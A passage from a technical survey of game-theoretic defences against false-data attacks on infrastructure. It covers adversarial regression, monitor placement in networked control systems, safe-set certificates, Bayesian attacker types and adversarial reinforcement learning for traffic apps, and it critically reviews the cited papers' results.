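which has no fraction and no squares. The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

In the one-sensor example, the sphere is a circle and the prediction is $1 + a + u/2$. The prediction is correct on the line $a = -u/2$, which passes through the centre and crosses the circle at two opposite points, corresponding to the weights 0.618 and $-1.618$. No finite weights correspond to the north pole, so the method assumes that an optimal set of weights exists.

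Minimising a quadratic function on a sphere is a well-studied problem. Wang and colleagues solve it with a Krylov method, which builds up the solution by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the data matrix. This avoids the slow matrix decomposition and takes advantage of zeros in the data. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 inputs and one in 10,000 entries nonzero, the method took 0.037 seconds, compared with 991 seconds for the cone program. On dense data, it was only 11 to 61 times faster in the main tests.

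The newest method is from Wei, Xu and colleagues' *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (April 2026). It keeps two copies of the solution and requires only the second to stay on the sphere. Each round improves the first copy, moves the second to the nearest suitable point on the sphere, and adjusts a correction term that pulls the two together. Every round solves a linear system with the same matrix, so the algorithm can factorise it once and reuse the result.

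Wei and colleagues timed all three methods on one computer with artificial data.

| Examples × inputs | Entries that are not zero | Cone program (2021) | Krylov method (2022) | Two-copy method (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | 342 s | 1.35 s | 0.68 s |
| 90,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | 490 s | 2.78 s | 8.97 s |
| 15,000 × 30,000 | 1% | 516 s | 6.48 s | 62.8 s |
| 5,000 × 10,000 | All | 27.2 s | 4.94 s | 12.5 s |

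The new method beats the Krylov method only in the first row, and even that result is doubtful. The 2022 paper reported that the Krylov method took 0.037 seconds on an older computer with data of the same size and sparsity, so the Krylov software seems to have run unusually slowly in the 2026 tests.

The proof that the new method always finds the best weights also has a gap. It shows that the method settles at a point where the error has zero slope along the sphere, and assumes that any such point is optimal. But the slope is also zero where the error is largest, which in the example is at a weight of 4.24, where the prediction under attack is 2.12. The 2022 paper gives the missing condition, which a user could check after the method finishes. In the tests on wine, building and insurance data, the method did reach the optimum, with a total error less than 0.01 percent different from the cone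 program's.

Speed was not the main obstacle for most infrastructure. The original halving method took only about four seconds with 100 inputs, and the Tennessee Eastman plant has just 41 sensors. The faster solvers matter for very large models, or for an operator who wants to solve the game thousands of times under different assumptions about the attacker.

### When no formula gives the attack

The spherical reformulation requires a linear model and squared losses. For other games, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, simulate the attacker. For a given set of weights, their algorithm improves the attack over, say, 100 small steps. It then calculates how a small change in the weights would have altered the final attack, and uses the result to adjust the weights.

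One way to do this calculation is to store all the steps of the simulated attack and work backwards through them, which is fast but needs a lot of memory. Another is to update the derivatives during the simulation, which needs little memory but takes longer as the number of altered inputs grows.

In one test, a wine brand hacks a rival's quality-rating system to push the system's scores towards 0. The attacker can change 11 measurements on each of 3,263 training wines, almost 36,000 numbers, so the model was trained with the backward method. Training took 132 seconds on average. As the attacker's incentive to falsify the measurements grew, ridge regression's error rose, while the error of the model trained on the game stayed almost constant. With almost no incentive, the two models performed alike.

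The gradient method is flexible, but it can end up at a poor solution, as in the one-sensor example. Naveiro and Ríos Insua ran their method from 20 random starting points on the wine data, and every run converged. They assume that the attacker has a single best response and that the learner knows the attacker's payoff.

### Several learners and one attacker

An attacker may target many organisations with the same false data. For example, several utilities might buy forecasts from one weather service and each train its own model on them. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, study $n$ learners who choose their weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ at the same time. The attacker sees all the models and makes one set of changes to the inputs that every learner receives. He minimises the squared differences between the learners' predictions and his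 targets, summed over the learners, plus $\lambda$ times the squared change in the inputs.

If all $n$ learners use the same weights, the attacker behaves as he would against a single learner with $\gamma = \lambda/n$, because he is penalized only once for a change that benefits him through all $n$ predictions. In the one-sensor example with $\lambda = 1$, each of five learners with weight 1 predicts 1.83 under attack, whereas a single learner would predict 1.5.

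In equilibrium, the attacker best responds to all the models, and no learner can lower its cost by changing only its own weights, given how the attacker would react. The attacker's best response again has a formula, so Tong and colleagues substitute it into each learner's cost. This leaves a game in which only the learners move, simultaneously, and its Nash equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game.

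The substituted costs are hard to work with because they contain the inverse of a matrix that depends on everybody's weights. Tong and colleagues replace each cost with a simpler upper bound. They prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all learners use the same weights $\theta$, and that these weights minimise

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \frac{\beta(n+1)}{2\lambda^2}\,\|z-y\|^2\,\|\theta\|^4.$$

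Each learner can train its model by solving a convex problem, without information about the others' choices. The problem resembles ridge regression, but the penalty uses the fourth power of the weight vector's length and grows with the probability of attack, how far the attacker wants to shift the predictions, and the number of learners.

The learners still protect each other too little. Large weights at one utility encourage the attacker to falsify more, which also harms the other utilities. If the learners agreed on common weights to minimise the sum of their simplified costs, the factor in the penalty would rise from $(n+1)/2$ to $n$, or from 3 to 5 with five learners.

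The upper bound also discards the direction of the attack, because it keeps only the squared distance between $z$ and $y$. In the example with one learner, when the attack is certain, the formula gives a weight of 0.59, close to the exact answer of 0.618. But it gives the same weight when the attacker's target is 0, although the best weight is then 1.

Tong and colleagues tested five learners on red wine scores, Boston house prices and ratings of how likely PDF files are to contain malware. When the learners knew the attacker's parameters, their models were much more robust than ordinary least squares, ridge regression and lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. The advantage mostly survived when the learners estimated these parameters wrongly, although overestimating the attacker worked better than underestimating him.

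On the house-price data, the learners were trained to expect an attack 30 percent of the time, which made them do worse than the ordinary methods when none came. They also did worse than lasso on the PDF files when there was no attack, but for a different reason. In that test they were trained to expect no attack, so their penalty was zero and they were using plain least squares, while lasso still had some regularisation.

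### From wine scores to sensors

None of these datasets comes from a power grid, road network or chemical plant, and the researchers set the attackers' targets by simple rules. Most of the experiments since 2021 measure how quickly and accurately a method solves the game, not whether real attackers behave as the game assumes. The results would carry over to sensors only if the attacker's costs, targets and reachable inputs roughly matched the model.

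The squared cost makes sense for a wine producer, who may find it easy to alter a wine slightly and hard to alter it a lot. It fits a hijacked thermometer less well, because most of the effort goes into breaking in, and afterwards a false reading that is 10 degrees off is no harder to send than one that is 1 degree off. In the model, $\gamma$ is then close to zero and the prediction under attack is close to $z$ for any weights that aren't themselves tiny, so choosing the weights carefully would achieve very little. It is easier to handle sensors that differ in how hard they are to alter, because the learner can rescale each input until a unit of change is equally hard to make on every sensor.

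Identifying the attacker's target is less of a problem when the motive is clear. In the forecasting case, the electricity generator wants low forecasts, so the utility knows the direction of the attack even if it doesn't know the exact target. A learner who gets the direction wrong can do worse than one who ignores the attacker. In the example, if the attacker wants 0, a weight of 0.618 gives a prediction of 0.45, while the naive weight gives 0.5. An operator with no idea who might attack needs the methods for attackers of unknown type, covered later.

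The basic model also lets the attacker change every input, including ones such as the date that he couldn't plausibly falsify. If he controls only a known group of sensors, the derivation and the S-lemma argument still work with $\|w\|^2$ replaced by the sum of squared weights over that group. The learner can then rely more on inputs the attacker can't change. If the attacker can choose any $B$ sensors, he will pick those with the largest weights in absolute value. The learner's problem then no longer has a single quadratic constraint, so the exact solvers don't apply without modification.

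An alarm would restore a limit on what the attacker can do, but it would be a hard limit instead of a rising price. If he can shift sensor $k$ by at most $\eta_k$ without setting off an alarm, the most he can move a linear prediction is

$$\sum_{k \in A} |w_k|\,\eta_k,$$

where $A$ is the set of sensors he controls. This suggests penalising the absolute value of each weight in proportion to how far its sensor can drift unnoticed. A sensor that its neighbours check closely could then keep a large weight, while one that nothing else checks would get a small one.

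## Placing monitors in a control network with known dynamics

In the chemical plant, detectors fitted to past data determined how far a reading could drift unnoticed. Control engineers often know the equations that govern a system and can predict its readings from those instead. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual detector of this kind, which runs the equations alongside the real process, using the same commands, and compares the computed readings with the reported ones. The equations also cover inputs that nobody has recorded, so the defender can work out the worst undetected attack, whatever its shape, and place sensors accordingly.

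### An attack on one node to disturb another

Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2023), in *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks*, study a network of $N$ nodes. Each node has a single number $x_i$ as its state, such as the deviation of a tank's water level from its normal value. Local feedback of strength $\theta_i$ pulls the state back to zero, and links pull it towards the states of the neighbouring nodes $\mathcal N_i$:

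$$\dot x_i = -\theta_i x_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i} (x_j - x_i).$$

The defender places monitors on a set $M$ of at most $n_s$ nodes. The attacker sees $M$, picks one node $a$ and adds a signal $\zeta(t)$ to its input. Before the attack every state is zero, so any movement at a monitor is suspicious. An alarm sounds if the energy of a monitored state, meaning its squared value averaged over time, exceeds a threshold $\delta_m$. The attacker wants to disturb some other node $\rho$ as much as he can without an alarm, and the worst-case damage is

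$$J_\rho(a,M) = \sup_{\zeta}\ \|x_\rho\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_m\|^2 \le \delta_m \ \text{ for every } m \in M.$$

The defender doesn't know the target, so it gives every node other than $a$ a positive probability and averages $J_\rho$ over them. It minimises this average plus the sensor cost, while the attacker chooses $a$ to maximise the average. The game is effectively zero-sum because the attack doesn't affect the sensor cost.

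### When the damage has no limit

In a line of four nodes, the target is node 1, the attacker is at node 2 and the only monitor is at node 4. The attacker injects a rapid oscillation of frequency $\omega$. Each node it reaches, including node 2, smooths it and divides its amplitude by about $\omega$, so the amplitude is divided by about $\omega^2$ at the target and $\omega^3$ at the monitor. At a frequency of 10, an injected amplitude of 1,000 moves the target by about 10 and the monitor by about 1. At a frequency of 100, an amplitude of 1,000,000 moves the target by about 100 and the monitor still by only about 1. The attacker can keep raising the frequency and amplitude together in this way, so the damage has no upper bound.

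With the monitor on node 3, the target and the monitor are equally far from the attack. If every node has a feedback strength of 0.5, the target swings at most about 1.35 times as much as the monitor, which limits the damage to about 1.8 times the alarm threshold. But the attacker can move to node 1 and target node 2, which is again closer to the attack than the monitor is.

In general, the damage is finite only if some monitor is no more steps from the attacked node than the target is. Any neighbour of the attacked node might be the target, and even a tiny probability of infinite damage makes the average damage infinite. The defender therefore has to place monitors on a dominating set, so that every node either has a monitor or is next to one that does. On the four-node line, nodes 2 and 3 form such a set, and no single node does.

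Monitors can also miss a growing signal if its effects reach them by different routes and cancel out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that strong enough feedback at every node prevents this. With such feedback, the damage is finite if and only if the monitored nodes form a dominating set.

Real attackers can't inject a huge signal at whatever frequency they choose. In an earlier game about convoys of vehicles, Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems*, exclude rapid oscillations because a heavy vehicle can't change its acceleration abruptly. In a stable network, any limit on the injected signal's energy also keeps the damage finite. If the set of monitored nodes isn't dominating, a strong, fast signal could therefore do a lot of harm unnoticed, but this doesn't imply that the harm would be unlimited.

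### Finding the best set

To compute the damage for one attacked node and one target, the defender looks for weights $\gamma_m$ such that

$$\|x_\rho\|^2 \le \sum_{m \in M} \gamma_m \|x_m\|^2$$

for every possible signal. If no alarm sounds, the damage is then at most $\sum_m \gamma_m \delta_m$. A semidefinite program, the type of convex problem that also solved the regression game, finds the weights that make this limit as small as possible. By a relative of the S-lemma, the smallest limit equals the worst-case damage.

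The defender repeats this for every dominating set, attacked node and target. For each set, it finds the attacked node with the highest average damage. It then picks the set with the lowest sum of this damage and the sensor cost. It can also formulate the whole search as one mixed-integer program.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a random network of 50 nodes with up to three monitors. Only 20 of the 20,875 possible sets were dominating. Average damage under these 20 sets ranged from 47.98 to 48.42, so once the defender had a dominating set, solving the rest of the game improved the result by less than 1 percent. The reported total costs imply a sensor cost of 1.82, although three sensors at the stated price should cost 15, but this doesn't change the ranking of sets of equal size. Every alarm threshold was 1, so even the best placement let the attacker disturb a typical target with 48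 times the energy that would set off an alarm at a monitor.

Three monitors were enough only because the test network was dense. Any two nodes had an even chance of a direct link, so a typical node had about 25 neighbours. If no node had more than three neighbours, as might be the case in a water network, a monitor would cover at most four nodes, and the defender would need at least 13 monitors to cover 50 nodes. With fewer, every placement allows infinite damage, so the game can't be used to rank placements.

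Nguyen and colleagues point out that larger random networks have fewer dominating sets of a given size. They count this as an advantage because it shortens the search, but it is mostly a disadvantage for the defender. At this density, a network of 50 nodes has on average about 37 dominating sets of three nodes, while a network of 100 nodes has about 0.4, so most 100-node networks would have none.

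### Several attacked nodes

Pirani and colleagues' game uses a different payoff, the attack's visibility, which is the largest response that the injected signals can produce at the sensors for a given amount of energy. The attacker chooses $f$ nodes to minimize the visibility, and the defender places $f$ sensors to maximize it. The vehicles follow a reference vehicle, and the network is a tree. With one attacked node and one sensor, the visibility is the number of links that the path from the reference vehicle to the attacked node shares with the path to the sensor.

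When the reference vehicle is in the middle of a line, one player always wants to switch sides, as with one sensor and two routes, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. Pirani and colleagues prove that this happens with one attacked node whenever removing the reference vehicle would split the tree. With several attacked nodes, a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists on some trees but not others. A mixed-strategy equilibrium always exists, as in any finite zero-sum game.

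A Stackelberg solution also always exists, because the defender has finitely many placements to compare. But in this example, wherever the defender puts the sensor, the attacker picks the other side and the visibility is zero. To do better, the defender would have to hide the sensor's position, as in the games with random activation, or buy a second sensor.

The Stackelberg solution is easy to compute on a tree. When vehicles communicate in both directions, the defender should place sensors as far as possible from the reference vehicle on each chosen branch, and the attacker chooses nodes as close as possible to that vehicle. The players then only have to decide how many sensors or attacks to assign to each branch. With three separate branches, two sensors and two attacks, each player has six possible allocations, so the defender compares 36 combinations. Checking all pairs of placements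 on a tree of 100 nodes would require comparing about 24.5 million.

In a convoy with the reference vehicle at the front, a pure Nash equilibrium exists for any number of attacks. Moving the reference vehicle towards the middle never makes attacks more visible and can make them less visible.

Visibility is a questionable payoff because it ignores damage and measures the response to the signal that is easiest to detect, which a stealthy attacker would avoid. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar objection to a later version of the game, which subtracts a multiple of the visibility from the damage, because the two can come from different signals. Their own payoff requires the same signal to cause the damage and stay hidden.

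Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2026), in *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks*, extend that payoff to several attacked nodes. They find that when the attack's energy is unlimited, the damage is finite only if there are at least as many monitors as attacked nodes and the monitors respond to the injected signals in sufficiently different ways. With two signals and one monitor, the attacker can raise one signal and lower the other so that their effects cancel at the monitor but not elsewhere. However, the paper's model allows only nonnegative signals, which can't cancel, so the condition applies instead to an attacker who can also inject negative signals.

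The same paper gives a much faster calculation for networks whose states can't be negative, such as traffic or water volumes. The calculation considers only constant signals, so the size of its main constraint depends on the number of attacked nodes instead of the size of the network. The result is exact if the network is robust enough without monitors, and is otherwise a lower bound. In tests on networks of 100 to 200 nodes that didn't meet the robustness condition, the lower bound typically equalled an upper bound that is also quick to compute. A companion method for placing monitors came close to the optimum on networks of 20 and 30 nodes, but it usually used one more monitor than the budget allowed.

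### An attacker who has to guess the defence

In *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira, 2025), the attacker doesn't see the monitors but works out where they are likely to be. Both players reason only to a limited depth. A level-0 defender places monitors at random. An attacker at any level best responds to a defender at the same level. A defender at level 1 or above minimises the worst damage that an attacker at any lower level could do.

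The test network had ten nodes, three monitors and three attacked nodes, and the attack's energy was limited. The planned damage in the table excludes the sensor cost of 3.

| Defender's level | Damage the defender plans for | Damage if the attacker guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No plan | 817 |
| 1 | 13 | 408 |
| 2 | 24 | 390 |
| 3 | 38 | 713 |
| 10 | 179 | 665 |
| 11 | 195 | 322 |
| 17 | 316 | 316 |

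The level-1 defender expects a naive attacker and is badly wrong if the attacker thinks one step further. Thinking further ahead doesn't reliably help the defender, since the level-3 and level-10 defenders do worse than the level-1 defender against an attacker who guesses correctly. From level 17 on, neither player changes strategy, and the monitors are the same as in the full Stackelberg solution against all 120 possible attack sets, although the defender had to consider only 17 of those sets. The hierarchy can therefore also be used to solve the full game, much like the growing lists of routes and configurations that Lin and colleagues used.

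This attacker optimises perfectly, but possibly against the wrong defence. Because his gain is the defender's loss, a wrong guess never increases the damage, and the level-17 monitors limit the damage from any attacker to 316. The same would hold for an attacker who chose his nodes or signal carelessly. A defender sure of facing a level-0 attacker could reduce the damage to 13 by using the level-1 monitors, but would risk 408 if the attacker turned out to be at level 1. Evidence that attackers reason badly is therefore a reason to expect less damage under the Stackelberg defence, and it justifies abandoning that defence only if the defender can predict their mistakes.

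### Committing to a safe region

Monitors limit the damage by forcing the attacker to hide. A controller can also limit it by counteracting the attack, whether or not anyone detects it. Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*, have the defender commit to a region that the system must stay in. The next state is

$$x^+ = Ax + Bu + c + Ed + \delta,$$

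where $u$ is the control command, $c$ is a constant, $d$ is an ordinary disturbance and $\delta$ is the attack. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the defender chooses how far out each side is:

$$S(b) = \{x : Cx \le b\}.$$

The attacker sees $b$ and chooses parameters $\rho$, which determine the set of injections $\Delta(\rho)$ available to him within a budget. For instance, he may divide his effort between two channels.

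The payoff is the margin $\varepsilon(b,\rho)$. This is the furthest distance by which the defender could move every side inwards and still be able to bring the system inside the smaller region at the next step, from any starting point in $S(b)$ and against any permitted disturbance and injection. A margin of zero or more means that the system can stay in the region forever. The defender solves

$$\max_b\ \min_\rho\ \varepsilon(b,\rho).$$

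For a given region, the margin is a concave function of the attacker's parameters as long as the injection set keeps the same basic shape. A concave function is lowest at a corner, so the defender loses no accuracy by checking only finitely many attacks. The defender solves one linear program for each basic shape of the safe region.

The example is a simplified power grid whose operator controls a generator and a battery. The two states are the deviations in frequency and mechanical power. Frequency must stay within 0.2 hertz of normal, a deviation of 1 in the model's units, and the controller acts every 0.2 seconds. The attacker has a budget of 0.6, and an injection into the power channel uses twice as much of it as an equal injection into the frequency channel. For a fixed region, the defender needs to check only three attacks: no injection, using the whole budget on frequency, and using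 it all on power.

If the controller observes the disturbance and the injection before it acts, the best margin is 0.6436. The region that achieves it is a rectangle with two corners cut off, and the best plain rectangle has a margin 26 percent lower. If the controller observes only the current state, the best margin drops to 0.1597 and cutting the corners doesn't help. The lower margin is the relevant one for most operators, because an attacker has no reason to announce an injection in advance. That margin still guarantees that the frequency stays within the limit. Each extra unit of frequency injection reduces the margin by at most one unit, so the same region would remain safe if the budget grew from 0.6 to about 0.76.

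Athanasopoulos and colleagues call the attack false data injection, but their controller always receives the true state. The attack changes how the grid's state changes over time, as a falsified command would. A falsified frequency reading would make the controller respond to a state that the grid isn't in, and the certificate doesn't cover that case.

### What the equations add, and what happens if they are wrong

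These guarantees hold for every signal the model allows, including signals unlike any in past records. For the neural detectors in the chemical plant, the search for attacks found only a lower bound on the possible damage. Part of this difference comes from linearity rather than physics, since Ghafouri and colleagues could also compute the exact worst attack on a linear regression detector. The equations also describe how an attack spreads over time, which detectors that check one moment at a time do not.

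A defender who knows the system's equations still needs data. The 2023 game has no noise and therefore no false alarms, so the defender can lower every threshold until the damage is negligible. In a real plant, the false-alarm rate limits how low the thresholds can go, and the operator has to measure that rate. Some systems, such as city traffic, may have no reliable equations, in which case a trained predictor is the only option.

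A monitor based on the system's equations can't protect against an attacker who knows them and controls both the commands and the readings. He can subtract the effect of his commands from the readings. Anand and colleagues note that such attacks are provably undetectable. A trained detector that saw only those readings would also fail, because they would match normal operation exactly.

Errors in link strengths affect the size of the guaranteed damage. Two earlier papers treat a simpler game with a known target, one monitor and simultaneous moves. Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2022), in *A Single-Adversary-Single-Detector Zero-Sum Game in Networked Control Systems*, assume exact equations and find a mixed Nash equilibrium by linear programming. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2022), in *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement*, let each link's strength vary by up to 5 percent.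 They compute the worst damage in each of 450 random versions of a ten-node network and set the payoff at the level exceeded in only a small share of versions.

With that share set at 8 percent, the defender always monitors node 6. At 15 percent, the defender monitors node 2 about 5 percent of the time, but this improves the payoff by less than 0.1 percent. More importantly, the guarantee no longer limits the damage in the remaining 8 or 15 percent of cases. The share is also an estimate. With 450 samples, it is guaranteed only to be within 6 percentage points of the true value, with 92 percent confidence. Testing a trained predictor on past data gives the same kind of statistical guarantee.

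The safe-set game handles model error better because its margin allows for it. With a margin of 0.1597, the grid stays in its region as long as the equations' prediction for the next step is off by no more than that amount, or about 0.03 hertz if only the frequency is off.

An error about which links exist can be much worse. The monitors still form a dominating set if the defender has overlooked a link. But if the defender's map includes a link that doesn't exist, some node may have no monitored neighbour, and damage is no longer guaranteed to be finite. Power grids routinely lose links when operators open a line for maintenance. Checking whether the monitors still cover every node takes a computer only a moment, so operators could do it before each switching operation.

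## Learning a defence against attackers of unknown type

In the control networks, the attacker's gain was always the defender's loss, so the defender knew what he was after. Real operators often don't. The same false reading could come from a thief, a rival company or a saboteur, and each would respond differently to the same defence. A Bayesian Stackelberg game gives the attacker a type $\theta$, which he knows and the defender doesn't. The defender holds a probability $\mu(\theta)$ for each type and commits to a strategy $x$, and the attacker then plays the best response of his type, $y_\theta(x)$. The defender solves

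$$\max_x \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\, U_D\big(x, y_\theta(x)\big),$$

and a solution, together with every type's best response to it, is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give the example of a defender with one guard for two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds, and a failed attack gives both players 0. One attacker, whom we call the thief, gets 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. The defender's best strategy against the thief is to guard A three quarters of the time and B the rest. The thief then expects 0.75 from either target and, under strong tie-breaking, attacks A, so the defender's expected loss is 0.25. Another attacker, the saboteur, gets 1 from a successful attack on either target. The best defence against the saboteur is to guard each target half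 the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.5.

Suppose the defender believes there is a 0.8 probability that the attacker is the thief. If the defender guards A three quarters of the time, it still loses 0.25 to the thief, but it loses 0.75 to the saboteur, who attacks B. The average loss is 0.35. The even split loses 0.5 to either type. A defender who knew the type would lose 0.30 on average, so not knowing it adds 0.05 to the average loss. If the thief's probability were below one half, the even split would be best.

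When the attacker's type is unknown, the method that solves one linear program per attacker action must solve one for every combination of the types' responses. With ten actions and five types, that is 100,000 linear programs. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that the general problem is NP-hard.

### A virtual power plant that tests its own sensors

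Algikar and colleagues apply this kind of game to a company that operates a virtual power plant, a fleet of small generators and batteries. The company doesn't own the power lines and usually has no map of them, so it can't use monitors based on the grid's equations. Instead it makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the voltages at other devices move as they should. For changes $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ in active and reactive power, the expected response is

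$$\Delta V \approx x_p\,\Delta P + x_q\,\Delta Q,$$

and the company estimates $x_p$ and $x_q$ by regression on its own past tests. An attacker who replaces the voltage readings without knowing the secret changes will leave this footprint out.

Larger changes are easier to recognise but disturb the grid more. Suppose the company sets its threshold so that 5 percent of readings without the footprint pass the test. If the footprint, measured over the whole test window, is twice as large as the noise, 36 percent of honest readings fail. If it is four times as large, about 1 percent do. (The paper's formula for the chance of catching an attack gives one minus the correct probability, so it falls as the footprint grows. The software probably has the correct version, because in the experiments the game led to larger perturbations.)

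The attacker's type has five parts: aggression $a$, stealth $s$, the time the attack starts, how steeply it builds up, and the method. The method may be to falsify voltage readings, alter the power commands sent to devices, or block messages so that the company sees old data. The size of the attack is proportional to $a(1-s)$. An attacker with aggression 0.8 and stealth 0.5 therefore sends the same signal as one with aggression 0.4 and no stealth, and the company can't distinguish them by the signal alone.

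The company's payoff is the chance of detection times a reward that grows with the attack's impact, minus a penalty for the perturbations. The attacker's payoff is the attack's impact minus the chance of detection and a penalty for large attacks. The existence proof allows payoffs that depend on both players' actions, but in the attacker's payoff the chance of detection depends only on his own attack, not on the company's perturbations. His best response is therefore the same whatever the company does in that episode, and moving first gives the company no influence over him. The company can affect him only in later episodes, through past outcomes and the retraining of the detector.

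The company models its belief about the attacker as a Gaussian process, the method used earlier to predict traffic flow. It scores each profile by how well it explains what the detector has reported. Similar profiles get similar scores, so evidence about one also affects the scores of those like it. After each episode, the company draws samples from the updated belief and keeps only their mean and covariance for the next one. This reduces computation but loses information. If the evidence pointed to either a very cautious attacker or a very aggressive one, the mean would describe a moderate attacker, which the evidence didn't support.

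The system detects attacks using a statistical test for the footprint and a neural network that estimates how likely a given attack is to be caught. The company retrains the network as the attacks change.

The perturbations come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The program takes the latest voltages and the game's solution as inputs, and its reward includes a penalty of $\lambda_D$ times the squared distance between its action and that solution. If the rest of the reward can rise by at most $L$ per unit of distance, moving a distance $r$ from the solution gains at most $Lr$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda_D r^2$, so an optimal program never moves further than $L/\lambda_D$. Algikar and colleagues use this to bound the company's loss by one term for its uncertainty about the profile and another for the distance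 from the game's solution. The bound assumes that the real attacker behaves like one of the modelled profiles.

### Scores on two test grids

The experiments used two standard distribution grids, one with 13 connection points and seven devices, the other with 123 connection points and 62 devices. In the hardest tests, the attack method changed within an episode and the defender had to identify it. The score, macro-F1, measures how well the defender identifies each of the three methods, averaged across them, and 1 is perfect. In the drifting tests, the attackers' typical profile changed over time. In the rewired tests, the grid's connections differed from those in training.

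| Method | 13 points, drifting | 13 points, rewired | 13 points, both | 123 points, drifting | 123 points, rewired | 123 points, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the game | 0.650 | 0.699 | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| TD3 alone | 0.571 | 0.608 | 0.620 | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| PPO with the game | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.587 |
| PPO alone | 0.625 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
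| Random perturbations | 0.606 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.517 |

SAC, a common reinforcement learning algorithm like TD3 and PPO, scored between 0.56 and 0.62 without the game. Two neural networks trained to recognise the footprint scored between 0.33 and 0.51, and conventional statistical alarms scored below 0.27.

In all six tests, adding the game to TD3 raised the score by 0.08 to 0.20, while adding it to PPO lowered the score by 0.015 to 0.08. Algikar and colleagues' conclusion that their method consistently beats reinforcement learning alone is therefore true only of the TD3 version.

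Scores also varied a lot between the ten runs. If the runs were independent, the gain for TD3 on the larger grid is about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. But TD3 with the game leads PPO alone on that grid by about one standard error or less. Its lead on the smaller grid over random perturbations, which need no model of the attacker, is also about one standard error or less.

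It is also unclear why the game helps TD3. On the larger grid, the game made the footprint stand out from the noise by an extra 0.14 decibels, or about 3 percent, which seems too little to explain a 0.18 gain in the score. Several methods also have exactly the same mean and spread in the rewired and combined tests, so the drifting attacker apparently made no difference to those runs.

None of the simulated attackers tried to beat the trained defence. Their signals came from sampled profiles, and in the drifting tests the distribution of profiles changed independently of the defender's actions. An attacker who worked out the secret perturbations could add the expected footprint to his false readings. Algikar and colleagues leave such attackers to future work.

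### Training a detector and an attacker against each other

A defence must be trained against an attacker who adapts to it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) does this for navigation apps. These apps estimate traffic from their users' phones, and researchers once made Google Maps show a traffic jam by slowly pulling a cart full of phones down a street.

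In the model, the time to drive along a road $e$ with $n_e$ vehicles on it is

$$W_e = f_e\left(1 + b_e\left(\frac{n_e}{c_e}\right)^{p_e}\right),$$

where $f_e$ is the time on an empty road, $c_e$ is the road's capacity, and $b_e$ and $p_e$ determine how quickly congestion builds up. With typical values of 0.15 and 4, a road carrying twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long as an empty one. The attacker sees every vehicle and adds false delays to the travel times that the app reports. Drivers tend to choose the route that looks fastest, so he can crowd them onto a few roads and create real jams. The defender sees a short history of reported times and decides at each step whether to sound an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false one costs the defender a fixed amount.

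The earlier paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad and Vorobeychik, 2023) looked only for damaging attacks and gave the attacker a budget. The 2026 model drops the budget because larger falsifications are easier to detect, so the attacker already has a reason to keep them small.

The procedure, called policy-space response oracles, builds a list of strategies for each player and ran here for ten rounds. The attacker's list starts with no attack, and the defender's with no defence. In each round, the computer trains a neural network to attack the current defence, then another to detect the current attacks, and adds each to its player's list. It then calculates the total travel time for every pair of strategies and uses linear programming to find the mixed Nash equilibrium. The next round trains new networks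 against the equilibrium mixtures. Lin and colleagues' method for hidden sensors built its lists in a similar way.

Eghtesad and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium, although in practice the detector's operator moves first. They justify this by arguing that the game is strategically zero-sum. The attacker maximises the total travel time $T$, and the defender minimises $T + c$, where $c$ is the penalty for false alarms. If $c$ depends only on the defender's strategy, then adding it to the attacker's payoff doesn't change which attack he prefers against any given defence. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with payoff $T + c$. By the minimax theorem, the defender's Nash mixture is then also its best commitment, provided the attacker doesn't see which detector the defender has drawn.

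The condition on $c$ holds only approximately, because whether an alarm is false depends partly on the attacker. An alarm is false if there is no attack when it is raised, so the attacker can turn a correct early alarm into a false one by waiting.

The difference should be small, because the model's penalty for false alarms is very small. With the published settings, a false alarm counts as much as delaying one vehicle by one time step. A detector that raised an alarm at all 50 steps would end any attack as soon as it began and incur a false-alarm penalty of at most 50, as much as one vehicle staying on the road throughout. Unless the software measures false alarms and delays on different scales, this would be an excellent defence on a busy network, much better than the equilibrium detector. A realistic penalty for false alarms would rule out the constant alarm but make the zero-sum argument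 less accurate.

Eghtesad and colleagues tested the equilibrium strategies on two artificial road networks and on the network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

| Road network | Size | Travel time above normal, both at equilibrium | Extra travel time from equilibrium attack over best other attack | Travel time saved by equilibrium detector over best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
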